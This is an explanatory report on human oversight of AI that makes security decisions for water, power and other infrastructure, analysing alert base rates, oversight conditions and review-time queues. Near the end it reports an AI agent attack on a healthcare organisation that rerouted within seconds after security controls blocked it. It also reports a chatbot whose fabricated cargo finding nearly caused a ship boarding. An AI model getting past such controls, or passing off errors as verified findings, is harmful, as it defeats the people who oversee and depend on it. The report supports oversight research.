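# Human oversight of AI that makes security decisions for critical infrastructure

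## Security decisions in infrastructure and where people enter them

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems that a society cannot do without for long, such as power grids, water works, transport and data centres. Their operators must decide many times a day whether something odd on a network or at a fence is an attack, and how to respond. AI now makes part of those decisions. Some AI systems only raise a warning, others recommend a response, and a few cut a machine off the network or lock an account without human approval. Human oversight means that a person, the overseer, watches, approves, stops or reverses what the AI does. How much the overseer can achieve depends heavily on the stage at which they enter the decision.

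### Computers that move things

Operational technology (OT) consists of computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers (switches that cut off electric current). An office network, by contrast, handles information such as mail, invoices and customer records. The programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that reads sensors and runs a pump according to a stored program, is a typical piece of OT. NIST, the US standards agency, also counts door-access systems as OT in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023).

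Plant operators often cannot reboot a misbehaving computer as office staff usually can, because the process has to keep running. Engineers may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Operational technology (OT) lasts ten to fifteen years, compared with three to five for office equipment, so some controllers run software that vendors no longer patch, and some lack the memory for security programs. OT security puts human safety first and then keeping the process running, while office security traditionally puts the confidentiality of information first.

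Ordinary security work can disrupt industrial control equipment even when there is no attacker. NIST records a routine network scan during which a nine-foot robotic arm came out of standby and swung 180 degrees. In another case, consultants testing a gas utility's office network strayed into the control system and locked it up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

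Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, describes one group that spent months mapping the control systems of US infrastructure and another that attacked Poland's renewable energy systems in December 2025. He also says operators are moving AI from supporting roles into the control of physical processes faster than they are learning to monitor it. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for operational technology (OT), so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

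### Who watches

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. It works from logs, the records that computers keep of logins, connections and changes. Its central tool is a SIEM (security information and event management) platform. ASD's ACSC (2025), the Australian government's cyber security centre, describes a SIEM as software that gathers logs from across a network and analyses them. The software raises an alert when something in the logs matches a rule or departs from a learned pattern. A first-tier analyst then triages the alert, either closing it or passing it to colleagues for deeper analysis.

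*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that security operations centers (SOCs) receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. According to *AgentSOC* (2026), a proposal for a largely automated SOC, analysts leave nearly 70% of alerts without further investigation. Any comparison between AI and human triage should start from these conditions, since human analysts rarely read every alert carefully.

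Physical security works in much the same way. Cameras and perimeter alarms cover fences and doors, screening checks the people, bags and vehicles that come in, and a guard decides whether an intruder or an animal tripped a sensor. AI that analyses images can do the first check. Physical and digital security also support each other. Plant staff often share a login, which hides who did what, and NIST suggests monitoring physical access to identify who was using it.

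### One alert from start to finish

In this invented example, an AI tool at a water company flags a remote session (a connection from outside the company's network) that is reaching pump controllers at 02:10. The tool proposes to isolate the controllers by cutting their network connections. An engineer may be fixing a fault from home, or an intruder may be using the engineer's password.

The first stage is detection. NIST lists unexpected remote logons among the common warning signs, such as a login by someone on holiday or a maintenance session nobody requested. AI tools learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. The joint guidance on AI in OT from CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and ASD's ACSC gives examples ranging from simple anomaly detection on the controllers to threat detection across the whole business. Behaviour that would look like an intrusion in an office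 may be routine in a plant, so NIST advises operators to set alert thresholds from the plant's own normal traffic and working habits.

Next, a person or a system has to judge the alert. Language models have quickly come into use at this stage. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes several coordinated models that query logs and gather evidence on an alert, though not with full autonomy. Tsegai and colleagues tested such systems by replaying four days of recorded activity from a business network, including a staged attack, and giving each system the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. Each system had to search the logs itself and then either close the alert or pass it to an analyst. They tested five common ways of organising a model's reasoning, and every one missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Empty searches were a large part of the problem.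 When searches for surrounding activity returned no records, four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result shows only that one search found nothing.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a different design on the same kind of model. One agent commits to a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. This version missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Reorganising the investigation produced this large improvement. The result is weak evidence about pump systems, however, because the data came from an office-type network and two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts.

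If the alert looks real, the next stage is to choose a response. This is usually containment, an action that limits an attack, such as cutting a machine off the network or locking an account. *AgentSOC* includes a module that weighs the security gain of each possible action against its harm to the business. It reports that existing products automate only parts of the work, and that analysts still answer for the decision and carry out the final response.

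A machine can carry out the response in seconds. SOCs use a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform for this, and ASD's ACSC lists shorter response times and more staff time for complex problems among its benefits. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey of the field, predicts that language models will move from assisting analysts to making complex decisions under human supervision, with the system executing predefined actions immediately. At the water company, the pump controllers lose their network connection at this stage.

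Restoration is the last stage and tends to be the slowest. Staff have to make sure the intruder is gone, reconnect the controllers and confirm that they are running the right program. After attacks on US water utilities in July 2026, the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) advised operators to compare the running program with a known good copy, and to check a backup for malicious code before loading it. AI seems to play a smaller part here, mostly in working out what happened. The 2025 survey predicts that AI agents will help with this root-cause analysis. The agents need records to work from, though, and Lee reports that too many industrial organisations collect so little data from their OT that they cannot reconstruct an incident.

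### When containment does the damage

Isolating a pump controller may stop operators from monitoring or controlling the pump, while isolating an office laptop interrupts one employee's work. NIST warns that responding to an incident in operational technology (OT) may involve shutdowns or disconnections that affect operations, and that remote sites without permanent staff take longer to bring back under control.

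CISA (2026) reported that intruders in the July 2026 attacks on water systems locked operators out by changing passwords and disconnected controllers by changing their network addresses. The attacks led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The FBI and EPA received reports of lost pressure and flooding, and noted that low pressure could let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems among the targets that month, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. Officials had no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, according to Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

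At 02:10, the tool at the water company proposes taking a controller off the network, which is part of what these attackers did. Unlike the attackers' victims, a company that isolates its own controllers still has the passwords and knows what it has done, and a controller without a network connection may keep running its stored program. The FBI and EPA found that the effect on each utility depended on what the controller did, which model it was and whether staff could switch to manual operation. An overseer needs to know these facts about the pumps to judge whether isolation is the cautious choice.

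Missing data can also disrupt other systems. In 2008 a software update on one computer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia reset data on the control system. The plant's safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in cooling water and shut the reactor down for 48 hours, although the water was still there. Cutting off a pump controller similarly removes its readings from every other system that relies on them, and some of those systems may react.

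People sometimes knowingly choose a security action that causes harm. When criminals encrypted Colonial Pipeline's office computers in May 2021, the company shut down more than 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline to contain any damage. NIST, writing while the investigation was still open, knew of no evidence that the malicious software had directly affected the operational technology (OT). The company could not be sure how far the attackers had got, so this lack of evidence does not make the shutdown a mistake. Deciding which actions an AI may take alone involves weighing the harm of such actions against the harm of waiting.

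### How often an alert is real

Whether isolation is justified depends first on how likely the attack is. That likelihood depends on the detector's false alarm rate (how often it flags harmless events as attacks), its miss rate (how often it treats attacks as harmless), and the base rate (the share of all events that are attacks). People tend to forget the base rate.

Suppose the water company sees 10,000 remote sessions a month, of which 2 are hostile. The tool catches 95% of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. An average month then looks like this:

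| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile sessions | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Harmless sessions | about 50 | about 9,948 | 9,998 |

The chance that an alert is real is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts:

1.9 / (1.9 + 49.99) ≈ 0.037, or about 3.7%.

The tool correctly classifies 95% of attacks and 99.5% of harmless sessions, but about 96 of every 100 alerts are false. Harmless sessions so outnumber attacks that even a 0.5% error rate among them produces far more false alerts than true ones.

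Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to computer security. He imagined a small site that produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson expected staff to learn quickly to ignore such a system. He cited lore from physical security that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during the working day, when the guards are used to false alarms. This was his opinion, which he had not measured, and he called his own probabilities subjective. The arithmetic holds for any inputs, but those for a real water company could be quite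 different.

A higher catch rate would hardly help the overseer. If the tool caught every hostile session, the share of real alerts would rise only from 3.7% to 3.8%. For half of the alerts to be real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to about 0.02%. The base rate of hostile sessions can also change. During a campaign like that of July 2026, the company might face 20 hostile sessions a month, and about 28% of alerts would then be real with the same tool and settings. An overseer who knows about the campaign should therefore treat the same alert as more likely to be real.

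The alert is still useful because it raises the chance that the session was hostile from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 27. That is too high to ignore but, for most equipment, probably too low to act on without further checks. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem: acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. At the water company, an overseer who approved every proposal would isolate equipment unnecessarily about 50 times a month, while one who rejected every proposal would be right 96% of the time but would stop no attacks. The overseer needs more evidence to decide. A clue that is 26 times as common in attacks as in ordinary work would raise the chance to about even, and a phone call to the engineer might supply one.

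### In, on and out of the loop

Three common labels describe a person's control over an AI's action. With a human in the loop, the action waits for a person's approval, so the pump controllers stay connected until the overseer approves isolating them. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The tool would isolate the controllers at 02:10, and the overseer could reconnect them. With the human out of the loop, nobody can stop or reverse the action while it still matters. The tool would isolate the controllers, and staff would find out in the morning.

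The labels are handy but coarse, because they describe only the last step. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a finer scheme for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues separate four functions, each of which can range from fully manual to fully automatic. In the example they divide as follows:

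| Function | At the water company | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Collecting records of remote sessions | The tool |
| Information analysis | Working out that the 02:10 session looks hostile | The tool; the overseer can check |
| Decision and action selection | Choosing to isolate the pump controllers | The tool proposes, the overseer decides |
| Action implementation | Cutting the connections | The tool, once the overseer approves |

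In this arrangement, which most people would call "human in the loop", the overseer's approval depends on the tool's earlier choices about which records to collect and how to interpret them. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Here the overseer has gone from looking for attacks to checking a machine's findings, which requires different information.

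The same tool can also have a person in the loop for some decisions and not others. It needs approval to isolate a pump but not to let a session pass. The overseer reviews about 52 alerts a month and never sees the other 9,948 or so sessions, of which about one every ten months is hostile.

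## What makes human oversight meaningful

Human oversight is meaningful only if the operator could change the outcome and would do so when the evidence called for it. If the night operator at the water company approves every proposal without looking into it, the company isolates pump controllers about 52 times a month, just as it would with no operator. Its records would still show 52 human decisions.

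### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing. They reason that a person can reliably avert a harm only if some available action would avert it and the person knows about that action, is able to go through with it and wants to. In their view, an overseer is effective if and only if they meet all four conditions.

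| Condition | What the overseer needs | At the water company at 02:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that makes a real difference to the system or its effects | A working control that can isolate the pump controllers or keep them connected |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the options and their effects | The session's records, and what the pumps do without a network |
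| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and follow through | Being awake, attentive and free to act |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due | Caring more about the water supply than about avoiding a reprimand |

A broken stop button or an objection that everyone ignores by default does not give an overseer causal power. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options. The overseer can have gaps in their knowledge as long as they know enough to choose well. They lack self-control if they are severely short of sleep or if the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. A reflex can still count as a decision, as when someone slams a stop button milliseconds before a robot injures a worker.

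Sterz and colleagues reached these conditions by argument rather than experiment. They deliberately left words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different degrees of control. This vagueness is reasonable for a definition, but it lets a company claim to meet all four conditions without working out how much its operator needs to know.

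### Four versions of the night operator

An operator who sees only the AI's summary lacks epistemic access. The screen might show "hostile remote session, isolate pump controllers", with buttons to approve or reject. From this the operator learns only that the tool has raised an alert, and at this company an alert has a 3.7% chance of being real. With nothing to distinguish one alert from another, the operator can approve them all, reject them all or guess. The summary may also mislead, because "No related activity found" can mean that a search failed. Failed searches caused many of the misses that Tsegai and colleagues measured. To judge the alert, the operator would need the session log, the maintenance schedule, the engineer's phone number and a note of what each pump does when it loses its connection.

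Suppose the operator has all this but may not isolate pumps without a manager's consent. They can reject the tool's proposal but cannot carry it out, so they have causal power over only half of the decision. If the manager doesn't answer the call, the operator can do little to stop the intruder. The rule may still be sensible, since the manager may know that a reservoir is low and the town needs the pumps. Together the two have the knowledge and power that the decision requires, but neither has both. Sterz and colleagues' definition allows several people to share responsibility if each of them meets the conditions. For simplicity, they left out responsibility that only a group can hold, although they say the definition could be adapted to include it. Many infrastructure companies would probably need that extension, because they divide knowledge and authority between the control room and management.

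A company that blames the operator for every false alarm may weaken the operator's good intentions. An operator who approved every proposal would be reprimanded about 50 times a month, while one who rejected every proposal would avoid reprimands but let every attack through. Even if a careful operator isolated controllers only when further checks had raised the chance of an attack to one half, half of those isolations would still be mistakes in hindsight. Sterz and colleagues expect that having to explain a decision can keep an overseer attentive, but that one who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. The company would do better to ask whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence available at 02:10. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of overseers' work, adds that motivating and satisfying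 work could make good intentions more likely.

If one operator were responsible for 30 sites, and each site produced as many alerts as the water company, the operator would face about 1,560 a month, or one every 28 minutes on average, day and night. That might leave time for a phone call, but alerts do not arrive evenly. In a campaign like that of July 2026, attackers may try many water systems at once. The operator would also have to know how 30 different sets of pumps behave when isolated. An operator watching only one site would get fewer than two alerts a day, almost all of them false, and may struggle to pay attention.

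### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) respond to the debate on autonomous weapons, in which governments and campaigners were calling for "meaningful human control" but designers had no detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may only be pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on. They build on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people control an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this process to include machines and propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

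The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its operators and screens, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts. Whether it does depends on how it would behave in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave good answers but would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. The tool at the water company might similarly have learned to detect night-time work. To meet the tracking condition, it would have to treat an engineer's session at 02:10 differently from an intruder's.

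Reasons can change while the facts about the session stay the same. If the fire service needs full water pressure that night, the company has a strong reason to keep the pumps under control and look for another way to stop the intruder. A tool that reads only network records cannot respond to that reason, but an operator who knows about the fire can. The overseer may therefore be the part of the system that enables it to track such reasons.

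The tracing condition requires that people can trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That human need not have been in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver who was unable to drive safely at the time of a crash can still be responsible for it, because they chose to drink knowing that they would drive. At the water company, a needless isolation might trace back to the manager who bought a tool that shows operators no logs.

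The two accounts overlap, since Sterz and colleagues also build on theories of responsibility, but they can lead to different conclusions. Sterz and colleagues ask whether a particular overseer is equipped for the job, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether the whole arrangement responds to human reasons. A tool that isolates a controller at 02:10 with nobody watching could pass the tracking and tracing tests if engineers had thought through the conditions in advance. It would have no effective overseer by Sterz and colleagues' standard unless someone could still step in or undo the action. The operator and manager who divide knowledge and authority between them could also pass the tracking and tracing tests together, even though neither passes alone.

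Tracking does not specify whose reasons the system should respond to. The security team may want the intruder out at once while the plant manager wants the pumps kept running, and a tool that tracks one's reasons will frustrate the other. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about whose reasons count, and that a system under meaningful human control can still pursue bad goals. Tracing requires at least one responsible human, and a company may simply choose the nearest person to fill that role.

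### The argument for a person in the loop

Companies and lawmakers often treat human approval as what makes an AI decision acceptable. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The AI will sometimes choose a harmful action.
2. A person reviews each action before it takes effect.
3. The reviewer can tell harmful actions from good ones.
4. The reviewer is able and willing to stop the harmful ones.
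5. Harmful actions therefore do not reach the equipment, and the decision is safe.
6. A person who could have stopped a harmful action is answerable for it.
7. Someone is therefore accountable for every decision.

At the water company, a person reviews only the AI tool's proposals to isolate, so human approval offers no protection against attacks that the tool misses.

The reviewer's ability to tell good actions from bad is harder to establish. Reviewers can make mistakes as long as they prevent more harm than they cause. An operator who rejects everything prevents about 50 needless isolations a month but lets through 1.9 attacks that the tool would have stopped. This is better than letting the tool act alone only if a successful attack does less harm than about 26 needless isolations. For a pump that supplies a hospital, either could do more harm, and a company that has never estimated the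 two harms cannot know whether its reviewer helps.

### The evidence that people cannot do it

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or passed laws, and compares the oversight they require with research on how people use algorithms. None of the policies that call for "meaningful" oversight defines it precisely. Green concludes that most of the research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight that the policies assign to them.

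Some failures come from trusting the algorithm too much. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Other failures come from overriding good advice. Judges in several US jurisdictions often rejected recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Explanations, a common remedy in the policies, sometimes led people to trust wrong advice more. Green also cites evidence that people still over-rely on automation after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

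Sterz and colleagues call the research mixed, citing studies in which human operators caught the errors of automated systems. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of its mistakes. Oversight also depends on what the reviewer can check. The operator can call the engineer and ask whether they are logged in, but a judge cannot find out whether a defendant will commit another crime. Even when people can check, they don't always do so. Detroit police, for example, arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong.

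Green's evidence therefore refutes the general assumption that adding a person makes a system safe, but it does not show that an operator with good records and a phone would fail. A company would have to test this with its own operators.

Green also argues that an algorithm that needs many human overrides should be improved or abandoned. This seems right for a tool that is bad at its task, but it fits intrusion detection less well. Attacks are so rare that even a much better detector than the water company's would need some second check before anyone cut off a pump. Another automated system could do part of that checking, so the rarity of attacks is a stronger argument for a second check than for human review in particular.

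### Who takes the blame

If the reviewer cannot do the job, the argument's conclusion about accountability also fails. Green objects that oversight policies shift accountability from the leaders who decide how a system works to frontline operators with little power over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this problem its usual name, the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system and the people behind it.

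An operator who sees only a summary is an obvious candidate for blame after a needless isolation, because the log shows the operator's name beside the approval but not the information the screen left out. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so this operator, who lacked epistemic access, would not be morally responsible for failing to spot the mistake. They caution that legal responsibility can follow other rules. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that legally blaming people who lacked the relevant kind of control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

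Assigning people responsibility does not necessarily make them feel responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of moral responsibility in human oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants who had one. This finding is about how people saw their own part and is weak evidence of how well they would perform. Still, if a company names operators as responsible in a procedure to make them more careful, it should probably also give them a real choice.

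An operator who has the session log open and ignores it may still deserve blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe a duty that arises earlier. Before relying on an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, they argue, a pilot should check, or have others check, that it will let the pilot do what they ought to do. A pilot who neglects this can be responsible for a later collision even if they could do nothing in the final seconds. Pilots must rely on engineers and inspectors, so the failure may be theirs instead. On this view, a night operator should report that the screen shows no logs, and the tool's designers should make such faults easy to discover. Once the operator has reported the fault, most of the responsibility for leaving it in place lies with the managers who could have fixed it.

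### A false report about a Chinese ship

In a 2026 military case, some people passed on an AI's error and others caught it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) says that an intelligence report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

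*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) traces the error to an analyst at Special Operations Command who asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, its list of cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the analyst did not detect the error. The analyst also had AI write up the findings in the usual format for intelligence reports.

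Commanders received a document that looked like any other and treated it as accurate. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board a ship when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered a chatbot's mistake and halted the operation. CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026) and could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system (Feng, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, 2026).

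People made every decision in this chain. The commanders had causal power, since the military did call off the boarding. They lacked epistemic access, because the report's familiar format gave them no reason to suspect that a chatbot had identified the cargo. The analyst knew about the chatbot and still missed the error. The officials who caught the error had gone back to the intelligence behind the report, which the water company's operator cannot do from a summary alone.

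The comparison with infrastructure has limits. The commanders were judging an intelligence report and may not have known that they were overseeing an AI. Preparing to board a ship also gave officials time for a second look, which an intrusion at a pumping station may not. Nor does the case show how often people catch such errors, because errors that nobody notices don't make the news. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before.

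### Checks by institutions

Schuler reports that CNN found no single standard across the US military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI-generated information. Officials checked the ship's cargo in time, but another unit with different procedures might not have. Requiring a second person to examine the original evidence before anyone acts on an AI's finding would make oversight depend less on one person's alertness. It would also take time and staff, so an organisation would have to reserve it for actions that can do serious harm.

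Green proposes "institutional oversight", which moves the main check to before anyone uses the algorithm. An agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green would keep human judgement rather than leave governments to depend on algorithms alone, but he wants proof that people can oversee an algorithm before a policy relies on them to do so.

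At the water company, this would put the burden on the leaders, who, unlike the night operator, can redesign the screen, appoint a manager to answer the phone, change the rules on reprimands and hire staff for the other 29 sites. Before buying the tool, they could ask operators to work through recorded alerts, including some from real attacks, and check whether the operators made better decisions than the tool.

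Approving a tool in advance does not settle what to do about a particular session at 02:10. Someone must still judge that session, unless the company has already decided that the tool may act alone. Institutions can also approve a tool without scrutinizing it, and a manager who wants the tool may accept weak evidence that oversight works. Green proposes public review as a safeguard against this, but it suits a welfare algorithm better than an intrusion detector, because publishing what the detector misses would help intruders. A regulator could examine the evidence in confidence if it had staff who understood both the software and the pumps.

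## Whether a person can decide in time

The night operator at the water company can prevent harm only by finishing the review in time. Even with good records, full authority and the right motives, the operator will fail if an intruder needs ten minutes to cause harm and the review takes twelve.

### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the alert and the harm. A person can review an action before it happens only if

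time from alert to harm > waiting + noticing + gathering evidence + deciding + acting

At the water company the right-hand side looks like this when the operator has no other alert open:

| Step | Minutes | Finished at |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting in the queue | 0 | 02:10 |
| Noticing the alert | 2 | 02:12 |
| Gathering evidence (logs, maintenance schedule, a call to the engineer) | 6 | 02:18 |
| Deciding | 3 | 02:21 |
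| Acting | 1 | 02:22 |

The time available for a decision depends on the plant. A pump that fills a storage tank can stop for hours before customers lose water, but abruptly starting or stopping a pump can send a pressure surge through the pipes and burst one within seconds. Time also runs out when the overseer's action stops being useful, which may be well before customers notice anything. Once an intruder has changed a controller's password, as in the July 2026 attacks, isolating the controller still cuts off the intruder, but staff then have to recover the controller by hand.

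An operator can only start responding once the tool raises an alert. If an intruder needs 30 minutes to do damage and the tool takes 20 minutes to flag the session, the operator has only 10 minutes left, which is too short to decide what to do. To know whether its operators have enough time, a company therefore has to measure the tool's delay as well as the operators'. The draft European standard on human oversight also has clauses on reaction time.

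### Waiting in line

An operator who spends 12 minutes on each alert can handle 5 an hour. If an average of 4 arrive each hour, the operator is idle for a fifth of the shift, but some alerts still have to wait because they arrive at irregular times. When three arrive together, the operator can't start on the third for at least 24 minutes, even if the previous quarter of an hour was idle.

The simplest mathematical model of this is the M/M/1 queue. It assumes that alerts arrive at random and independently of each other, that the time each one takes varies randomly around an average, and that one person handles them in order. If the operator can handle 5 alerts an hour, the mean time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is

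1 / (5 − alerts per hour) hours

| Alerts per hour | Mean time to finish | Of which waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 4 | 60 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 4.5 | 120 minutes | 108 minutes |

Doubling the load from 2 to 4 alerts an hour triples the time to finish each one. At 5 or more an hour the formula no longer applies, because the queue has no stable average length. At 6 an hour the backlog grows by an average of one alert every hour, so work on the last alert of an eight-hour shift starts about 96 minutes after it arrives.

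The water company gets 52 alerts a month, or one every 14 hours, so its operator almost never has a queue. An operator who covers 30 such sites gets about 2.1 alerts an hour and needs 21 minutes on average to decide on each one. That would be acceptable for many pumps, though it is nine minutes longer than an operator with one site would need.

The model simplifies a good deal. If every alert took exactly 12 minutes to handle, the mean wait would be half as long, and at 4 alerts an hour the mean time to finish an alert would fall from 60 minutes to 36. Alerts that arrive in bursts would raise it. The model is still useful for comparing remedies. At 4 alerts an hour, adding a second operator who shares the same queue would cut the mean time by more than half, from 60 minutes to about 14, because both operators are rarely busy at once. Adding more operators could not bring it below 12 minutes,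 the mean time it takes to handle an alert.

### Why the queue grows during an attack

Alerts arrive faster during an attack because an intruder who moves through a network trips one rule after another. The staged attack in Tsegai and colleagues' test produced 225 alerts, which would be 45 hours of work at 12 minutes each. Software that groups related alerts would reduce this a lot, but the operator would then depend on it to group them correctly.

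Attackers also tend to strike many places at once when they learn of a new weakness. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports in its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* that after a flaw called React2Shell was disclosed, its analysts responded to more than 800 leads across more than 80 victims in four days, or over 8 leads an hour around the clock. A lead is not the same as an alert, and a large company has a large team, but one operator who needed 12 minutes per lead would have had more than 160 hours of work in those 96 hours.

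In the worst case for the operator with 30 sites, an attacker attacks all 30 at 02:10 and each site raises one alert. The operator finishes the first alert at 02:22 and the last at 08:10. The average site waits about three hours for a decision.

Each alert may also take longer to handle during an attack, because the engineer's phone is busy, the manager is talking to the police, and the logs contain traces of several simultaneous events. If gathering evidence takes 9 minutes rather than 6, the operator can handle only 4 alerts an hour, and a load of 4 an hour that was slow but bearable now creates a backlog that never stabilizes. An attacker who knows this can set off false alarms to hide the real one.

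Operators can sort the queue by likely harm instead of arrival time, and most of them probably should. They then review the hospital's pump early, but everything lower in the queue waits longer. If the AI tool does the sorting, it also determines which of its own proposals a person will see in time.

### How fast attackers move

Most measurements of attacker speed come from security companies, which sell faster defences and take the data from their own customers and investigations. The figures are also hard to compare, because companies start and stop timing at different events.

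The *2026 Global Threat Report* (CrowdStrike, 2026) measures breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another on the same network. The average for criminal intruders fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. In one case, the intruder began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. CrowdStrike's later Threat Hunting Report describes a 2026 case in which a criminal group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

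According to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes, compared with 285 a year earlier, while the other three quarters took longer. The figures come from more than 750 cases that Palo Alto Networks' responders worked on. Microsoft has since warned that AI cuts the time attackers need after a break-in to minutes (Coker, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, 2026).

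*M-Trends 2026* reports that the median time between one criminal group's break-in and its hand-off to another group fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). Kutscher is a vice president at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The hand-off is now almost immediate because the first group often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The figure may be less relevant to an overseer than it appears, since the second group does not necessarily do any damage within 22 seconds. But a minor infection can turn serious without warning, and Mandiant advises defenders to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. This advice is sound for each alert, but following it means that all alerts wait in a longer queue.

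Many intruders are in no hurry. Kutscher also reports that the median intruder in Mandiant's cases went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and that the median for espionage was 122 days. Twelve minutes of human review makes no difference to an intrusion that has lasted four months, and the company would gain more from better detection than from a faster response. But a patient intruder can choose when to act, and the last step may take seconds.

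As a rough test, suppose the tool flags an intruder on an office laptop as soon as the intruder gets in, and the intruder takes the average 29 minutes to move to another machine. In the M/M/1 model, the chance that a review takes longer than *t* hours is e^(−(5 − alerts per hour) × *t*). An operator with 2 alerts an hour would finish within 29 minutes about 77% of the time, and one with 4 an hour about 38% of the time. If the intruder needed four minutes, the operator would still be gathering evidence when the intruder moved.

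The situation at 02:10 is worse because the remote session has already reached the pump controllers, so an intruder would not need to move to another machine. None of the vendors' figures measures how long an intruder takes to do harm from there, so the company would have to ask its own engineers what someone could do to each pump in 12 minutes.

### What AI adds to the speed

*AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation in which one AI agent chose the tasks and another carried them out. After security controls blocked the first attempt, the attacking agent switched to a different route in 29 seconds. Seventeen minutes later it had five scrambled passwords from the server that controls logins. Defenders have long benefited from the time a human attacker needs to think after a failed attempt. CrowdStrike,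 which traced the case, linked the attacker to break-ins at 15 or more healthcare organisations. It could watch these agents closely because the attackers had left their own tools exposed on the internet, so the cases may not be typical.
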